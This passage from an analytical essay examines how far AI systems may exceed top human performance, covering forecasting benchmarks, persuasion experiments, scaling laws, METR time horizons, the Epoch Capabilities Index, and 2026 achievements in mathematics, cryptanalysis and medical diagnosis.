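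Genewein and colleagues list finite measurement precision, the speed of light and the difficulty of some computations among the limits on any superintelligence. They warn that such limits rarely settle whether a specific achievement, such as "curing" ageing, is possible. Many limits on computation apply only to the hardest cases or to exact answers. But where an exact answer is out of reach, an approximate one may already leave little to gain. If a delivery company's software finds routes within 1% of the shortest possible, no mind can shorten them by more than 1%.

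### What a perfect forecaster would score

Forecasting is a useful test case because researchers can score people and AI on the same questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of

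0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

No forecaster can expect a better score on that question. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% has 0.25. The best possible forecast improves on the 50% forecast by only 0.04, and the 60% forecast already achieves three quarters of that improvement.

However, the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster could find out. Suppose careful research splits events with a 70% chance into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. The best expected score is then the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The research improves the score by 0.04, four times as much as correcting the 60% forecast to 70%. An AI could therefore lower the apparent limit by finding more facts, but only if those facts exist before the event.

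### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that few real-world tasks leave as much room to exceed human performance as chess does. In a slide presentation based on it, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing), and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). Faster thinking removes only the computational limits. In medical research, someone still has to collect the missing knowledge from patients.

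AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes the central passage of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that many areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people who work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

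AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. It suggests that in 1980, people would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records, and then found that teams of them did even better. This history is a good reason to doubt claims that the current best is the limit. It doesn't show how much room for improvement remains, and AI Futures Project concedes that in forecasting it "may not be very much".

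In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) sympathises with such scepticism but thinks the best sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. These are reasons to think superintelligence might be less powerful and more uneven than its proponents expect, not that AI will stop at human level.

### AI against the best forecasters

ForecastBench is a regularly updated test on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some are about data series such as economic statistics or share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In its first comparison, in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, leading models then improved from a Brier score of 0.117 to 0.102 in about a year. That left them 0.017 behind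 the superforecasters, and the institute extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026.

AI probably matched superforecasters earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which need judgment about one-off events more often than data questions do. In early results on the data questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

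Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own firm, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the institute was comparing new AI systems with old forecasts on different questions and relying on statistical adjustments. In the firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions about weather, sport and finance reward access to data more than judgment. The firm has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the old forecasts and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

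A live contest avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports one between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals on Metaculus's scale, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the bots lost.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
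|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore held so far. AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly passed them. Current scores would look the same whether AI had reached a ceiling or was on its way to passing people, and no one can measure the distance to the ceiling directly. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that even a perfect record on easy questions would be unimpressive, so forecasters can only be ranked against one another.

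Forecasting results give some indirect evidence of a ceiling, though the market price does not seem to be the limit. *The copier line* finds that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse on market questions than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that copied the price would have done about as well as the best of them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus of heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. Its forecasts must have reflected something that the traders had missed.

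de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also doubts that AI forecasters are close to their ceiling, because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't read some web pages that people can. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems. It seems likely that AI will move somewhat ahead of the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but the arithmetic of the Brier score suggests that the lead in accuracy will look small.

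### Persuasion

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, predicts that both of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts will prove wrong. The evidence against the forecast about persuasion is stronger, although the experiments did not test exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online. Some debaters, both human and AI, received basic facts about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

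Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), 1,242 people took part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding, argued for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the AI's suggested answer about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. When the AI argued for wrong answers, quiz takers earned less.

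Those human persuaders were ordinary participants, though, not trained salespeople or negotiators. The quiz takers also had little to lose from a wrong answer, and people may resist much harder when their savings or their vote is at stake. The results show AI ahead of typical people at low-stakes persuasion, which is less than the prediction claims.

Persuasion does not seem to have reached its ceiling either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

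### Small leads on many decisions

A small lead on each decision can become a large one overall. Take the event with a true chance of 70%, and suppose that a prediction market prices it at 60%. The market's expected Brier score is only 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's. For 60 cents, the forecaster can buy a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. If the forecaster stakes a quarter of their money on each of 100 such events, and 70 of them happen, their money grows by a factor of

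(7/6)⁷⁰ × (3/4)³⁰ ≈ 8.7

This assumes that the events are independent and that traders never learn from their mistakes. Real traders would notice and move the price, so the advantage would shrink as the forecaster used it. An advantage in diagnosing patients or approving loans may last longer, because no opponent is trying to remove it.

AI can also be much faster than the best people even where its work is little or no better. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 80 times faster, from systems that are only about as accurate as the best people. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

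Fast, cheap AI also makes some new kinds of work practical. To estimate how an election result would affect the economy, a forecaster might consider ten other factors, each with two possible outcomes, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Alexander says it would be crazy to ask people to forecast all of them, but an AI could do it for a modest extra cost. Its answers might still be poor, because experts told Alexander that AI remained worse than top superforecasters at estimating how likely one event is if another happens.

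Using more copies or more systems doesn't automatically give better answers. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots alone. Adding copies or systems helps more when someone can pick out the best result.

### Waiting for the physical world

Even a very fast thinker has to wait for crops to grow and for patients to respond to treatment. If waiting takes up a share *w* of a project's time, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

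1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose a medical project takes ten years, five of them spent waiting for trial results. With AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people, the project would still take just over five years. It could finish in a tenth of the time, roughly the speed Genewein and colleagues expect of a superintelligence, only if waiting took up less than 10% of the original ten years. AI research has a milder version of this problem because its experiments run on computers.

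Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies limit experiments on people and institutions because mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because developers could not safely let them make mistakes on public roads. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It sees the long development of self-driving cars as a sign that AI learned inefficiently from experience, a weakness future systems may not share.

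The reply is convincing where the delay comes from needing many examples. A better learner would need fewer experiments, and many copies could run different experiments at the same time if there were enough laboratories. But neither better learning nor more copies would shorten an individual experiment. Doctors have to wait five years to find out directly whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years. They could stop sooner if an earlier sign, such as a substance in the blood, reliably predicted survival, but someone would first have to establish that it did by following patients long enough to see who survived.

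## Does scaling carry AI quickly past the human range?

Even where AI could outperform the best people at a task, developers still need a way to get it there. Since 2012 their most dependable way has been scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling has followed regular trends for years, and people who expect AI to pass quickly through the human range point out that those trends don't change at human level.

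### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers fit it to many training runs of different sizes. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) obtained

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of H(*p*), the unpredictability of human writing itself. The other two terms are error that a larger model or more text would remove. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes out at

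1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The computing power needed for training grows with *N* × *D*, so a developer with ten times as much computing power could make *N* and *D* each about 3.2 times as large. This would lower the loss to 1.86, and another tenfold increase would lower it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining removable error, so each gain is smaller than the last.

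The formula has no term that marks human level. Models surpassed people at what it measures, next-token prediction, before the models were much use at work. When Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess the next token in ordinary web text, the people did worse than one of the smallest versions of GPT-3.

That result also shows that prediction error is a poor guide to how well a model will do a given job. An accountant couldn't tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 whether the model can now audit a company. Genewein and colleagues note that performance often follows approximate power laws, but that simple scaling laws sometimes break down and some apparently sudden new abilities come from the way researchers score the test. When every part of a long answer must be right, for example, a small gain in accuracy on each part can greatly raise the chance of full marks. The same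 steady fall in error could therefore take a model through most of the human range at one task while barely improving its performance at another.

### Ten times a year

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computing power, so researchers often combine the two into effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed result to about a third:

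1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 times a year and call it conservative. One estimate they cite puts the gain from algorithms at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would make the total 22.5 times a year.

Suppose that going from a typical expert's level to a top expert's takes *k* factors of ten in effective compute. If effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, then

years to cross = *k* / log₁₀(*g*)

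At 10 times a year, the crossing takes *k* years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 times (algorithms improve sixfold) | 0.7 years | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4.5 times (spending stops growing) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 times (only the chips improve) | 5.7 | 11 | 23 | 34 |

The calculation assumes that developers put the extra compute into training better models. They could also use it to run more copies of an existing model, which would increase the number of digital workers without making any of them more capable.

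### How large is the gap?

The best-known estimate, now mainly of historical interest, comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that an AI that could do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, so *k* = 4. In his model, investors spend more as AI improves and AI takes over part of the research, so the crossing can take less than four years. He put the chance of it taking less than three years at 50%, and of it taking more than ten at about 20%. But he was writing before developers trained models to reason at length, and a gap between shares of the economy's tasks isn't the same as a gap between two experts.

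In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likened two actual models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, to a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and estimated that 4.5 to 6 factors of ten separated the models. The comparison with children is loose, since GPT-4 knew far more facts than any student and failed at things most children can do.

The history of chess gives a more exact figure, but only for one game. Professional level, a rating of about 2200, is 651 points below Kasparov's 2851. By Grace's estimate of 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, a program needed 11 to 22 doublings to close that gap, which is a hardware increase of 3.3 to 6.5 factors of ten. Her estimate from human brain size, 300 points per doubling, implies only about 0.65 factors of ten. If hardware grew tenfold each year, closing the gap would take between eight months and six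 and a half years.

In the Rosetta Stone comparison, AI takes about five years to go from the level of average people to that of top performers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that range spans about five factors of ten in compute, two or three of them above the level of domain experts. However, the comparison covers technical benchmarks, where language models do unusually well.

All these figures are rough because nobody has compared a series of models that differ only in effective compute with a graded sample of typical and excellent experts doing the same real work. The increase in effective compute needed to go from a typical to a top expert probably differs from job to job, and a new training method could change it for all of them. Anything from less than one factor of ten to six or more seems possible.

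### Time horizons

A more direct approach is to measure how fast AI is improving and leave compute out of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does this with time horizons. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software engineering and research, then gave the same tasks to models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how the fitting works. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

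chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours, and β = 0.6 roughly fits the published results. The model would then have a 40% chance at a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be

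12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours

So the same model has a horizon of a day and a half of work or little more than an hour, depending on how reliable it has to be. Neither figure measures how the model compares with a top expert, because a long task may be routine and need little skill.

The horizons have grown exponentially, and faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

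| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, were a little more cautious. In April two of them put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months, down from their earlier estimate of 5.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half that. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that METR's November update puts recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year.

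The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. When Cotra wrote, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the test at that time, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the rest were estimates. No task took longer than 30 hours, so any horizon beyond that was outside the test's range.

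With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the estimates substantially. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 7. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours despite the better record, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit a few silly mistakes. METR added much longer tasks in November, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

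*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should and the true trend could be different, but this possible bias remains untested.

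The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth around 2024 may have come from models passing through the range where difficulty barely rose, but that can't explain the growth since then, from several hours to about a week.

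### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. The method, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025, gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*. The predicted score is

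score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two benchmarks can share a scale because some models have been tested on both. Suppose an easy benchmark has *d* = 130, a hard one has *d* = 160, and both have *a* = 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 would score 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, while a model with an ability of 166 would score 97% and 65%. The hard benchmark separates the two models far more clearly, and a later model tested only on that benchmark still gets an ability estimate that can be compared with theirs.

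Epoch AI scaled its Capabilities Index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Readers need such estimates before they can conclude much from a two-point difference between models.

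Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that Epoch AI sees a faster trend in the ECI since early 2024. In late 2025 Epoch AI put it at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. The ECI rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, but the two can describe the same progress, because METR's formula has the same shape as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon *h* in place of the capability score *C*. Someone who calls progress steady and someone who calls it exponential may only be using different units, just as each fixed gain in a chess player's rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor.

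Like the scaling law, the index does not show where human performance falls. Researchers have to add that by testing people on the same benchmarks, as in the Rosetta Stone comparison.

### Money, power and chips

If each equal gain in ability needs ten times as much effective compute, AI improves steadily only while effective compute keeps multiplying. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the relation is that unfavourable or whether useful abilities grow in proportion to effective compute. In the unfavourable case, progress would slow as soon as growth in compute did, and the part of that growth that comes from rising spending can't last. If the world spent $500 billion on AI hardware in one year and multiplied that amount by 2.5 every year, annual spending would reach $7.8 trillion after three years and about $120 trillion after six, roughly the size of the world economy.

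Power and chips could run short sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. That would allow the largest runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until then. They found that electric power was the tightest limit, followed by the capacity to make advanced chips. A shortage of human data is a further constraint. There were signs of strain in early 2026, when, according to Todd, the price of renting computing power had risen by 30% in four months. It usually falls by about 30% a year.

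Individual developers can also get ahead of the trend for a while and then fall back to it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, appeared to represent six months' progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Todd thinks the jump may have been a fluke, or that Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every two months.

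The usual reply is that revenue from AI can fund its growth. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, faster than hardware spending, which grew 2.5-fold a year. That revenue can fund larger investments, but it can't outgrow the world economy either, and more money doesn't make power stations faster to build.

Whether these limits keep AI near human level depends on when they take effect. Genewein and colleagues think current trends could continue until at least the end of the decade, which by their estimate would increase effective compute another thousandfold. If AI is at the level of a typical expert now and *k* is 2, it would pass the top experts before then. If *k* is 6, it would be halfway there. If spending then stayed flat and effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the second half would take another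 4.6 years, for a total of 7.6. It could take longer, because flat spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too, as researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

### Longer thinking

Developers can also get better results from a trained model by running it for longer on each problem. In a 2021 study of programs that play the board game Hex, Andy Jones found that tenfold more compute in training improved performance about as much as fifteenfold more compute during play. If something similar holds for language models, a company that can't afford a training run ten times as large could match the resulting model on the most valuable problems by spending more on each answer.

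This matters more because the cost falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without growth in spending, the cost of running a given AI workload drops at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Actual prices have fallen faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an Epoch AI report that found no earlier transformative technology whose price for a given level of performance fell so fast. When o3 passed average workers on visual puzzles, it did so at a price hardly anyone would pay. An AI might likewise first pass the best people at such a price, then do so cheaply a few years later.

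Longer thinking also has diminishing returns. Going from a cent to ten dollars per answer is a thousandfold increase, but the next one would cost $10,000 per answer. Reinforcement learning has had a similar one-off boost. If it begins as 1% of the training budget and grows tenfold a year while the whole budget grows fourfold, it takes up about 40% after four years and can't grow much faster than the budget from then on. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted for this reason that the tenfold yearly pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. The first half of the forecast has come true, since Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages of training have begun to match and overtake the initial training in compute. If the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is right, the slowdown had not yet followed.

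Some people instead expect that time horizons will soon grow faster than exponentially. Their reasoning, as Todd describes it, is that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its own errors well enough for a task of several weeks, it should be able to manage one of several months too. A reader of his post objected that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to lead a project of a million lines of code. The objection seems right about people, who need years of experience for the larger job, but an AI might get the equivalent from training.

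### Scores that outrun usefulness

Even if the measured trends continue, they may overstate how fast AI is crossing the human range at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

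A gap that wide is partly a product of the 80% threshold. Some real tasks are impossible, for example because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing, and Naam lists such tasks among the objections critics raised. If 15% of tasks were impossible whatever their length, a model with the Opus 4.6 curve would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from about 71 minutes to about 7, even though its capability hadn't changed. Impossible tasks could thus account for a tenfold gap, but probably not for all of a gap of a factor of 33 or more.

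Other evidence supports the same conclusion as Naam's and doesn't depend on a threshold like this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, although two had the highest ECI scores of any model. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scaling has carried AI quickly through the tasks that benchmarks can score, but there is no comparable trend line yet for work like this.

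## How far ahead of people are the systems of 2026?

The lead of 2026's AI systems over people is too uneven to describe with a single figure. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In the same month, none of six leading models could do a research group's everyday work to the group's own standard.

### Theorems that nobody had proved

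The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any limit stays as close as possible to the number mathematicians would predict. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20 without a paper. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument.

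Volunteers checked the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

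People contributed a lot to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated attempts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, all of which people had worked out. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt.

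Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used AI models to draft a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The proof is already beyond what any person can check unaided, and mathematicians trust it because software can check it.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's systems had solved another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues describe a proof that constructs a flow, driven by an outside force, that breaks down after a finite time. It took 88 hours, according to Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside the atomic nucleus (Linford 2026, *OpenAI's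 Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Fermat's Last Theorem already had a human proof, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 produced a version that a computer can check in 30 hours (Linford 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*).

These leads are hard to measure, since a theorem either has a proof or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before Claude and Alpöge succeeded. But that was one problem, they started from everything the profession had learned, and problems on which AI fails rarely make the news. A list of problems fixed in advance gives a fairer measure. Daniel Litt credited AI with correct solutions to six to eight of the ten research problems of early 2026, though newer models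 would probably do better.

How quickly AI systems overtook people is easier to measure than how far ahead they are. Patel recalls that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a school mathematics competition. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school pupils compete, and in autumn 2026 they solved a problem that professionals had failed to solve for decades. At proving stated theorems, models went from the level of a gifted teenager to beyond the best mathematicians in little more than a year.

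One of the autumn's results does have a numerical margin. The fast Fourier transform splits a signal of *n* measurements into its frequencies, and phones and medical scanners use it constantly. The best method people had found needs about *n* log *n* operations. In October OpenAI published one that needs very slightly fewer, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the company proved that in the standard model of such calculations the true answer is about *n* √(log *n*). For a million measurements, log *n* is about 20, so the saving is a factor of

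20 / √20 ≈ 4.5

This leaves out constant factors, which could cancel the gain on any real computer. The November proof also shows that no method of this kind can do substantially better, so AI reached the limit of such methods within two months of passing people.

### An attack that two years of review had missed

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days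 After RSA-260* (2026).

Halving a key's strength makes it far more than twice as easy to break. A key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break takes only 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real messages at risk.

The result is impressive because the AI was compared with experts. But nobody knows how many hours those experts spent looking for this kind of weakness, and a reviewer with $100,000 and a free month might have found it too. The price will matter less each year if the cost of a fixed AI workload keeps falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. At that rate, the same $100,000 search would cost about $1,600 in three years.

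AI is also ahead in the volume of such work. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that found and confirmed nearly a thousand ways for an ordinary user to seize control of a Linux computer, and drafted repairs for them. Another AI project translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A team of good programmers could do either job, but far more slowly.

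### Tests with a human standard

Several 2026 tests have a human score or standard for comparison. These are the best AI results on each by November, except for the video game result, which comes from Epoch AI's test in October.

| Test | People in the comparison | Their result | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard medical cases | Generalist physicians with reference materials | 36% correct | 83% correct |
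| Typical emergency cases | Generalist physicians | 47% correct | 80% correct |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Human testers | Solved every environment | Score of 79% |
| Slay the Spire, hardest level | Top players | About 85% of games won | 20% of games won |
| Remote Labor Index | The freelancer who did the job | Sets the standard | Matched or beaten on 41.3% of projects |
| Epoch AI's staff work | Epoch AI's employees | Sets the standard | 82% of requirements met |

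The medical figures come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions, ordering tests and then making a diagnosis. On the very hard cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made about a quarter as many wrong diagnoses as the physicians. It did about equally well on both sets of cases, so its lead is larger on the hard ones mainly because the physicians did worse there, as one would expect of generalists facing diseases they rarely see. Although the study doesn't show how far the system would lead physicians who could call in a specialist, as they would in a hospital, its lead is large over generalists, the doctors most patients see first.

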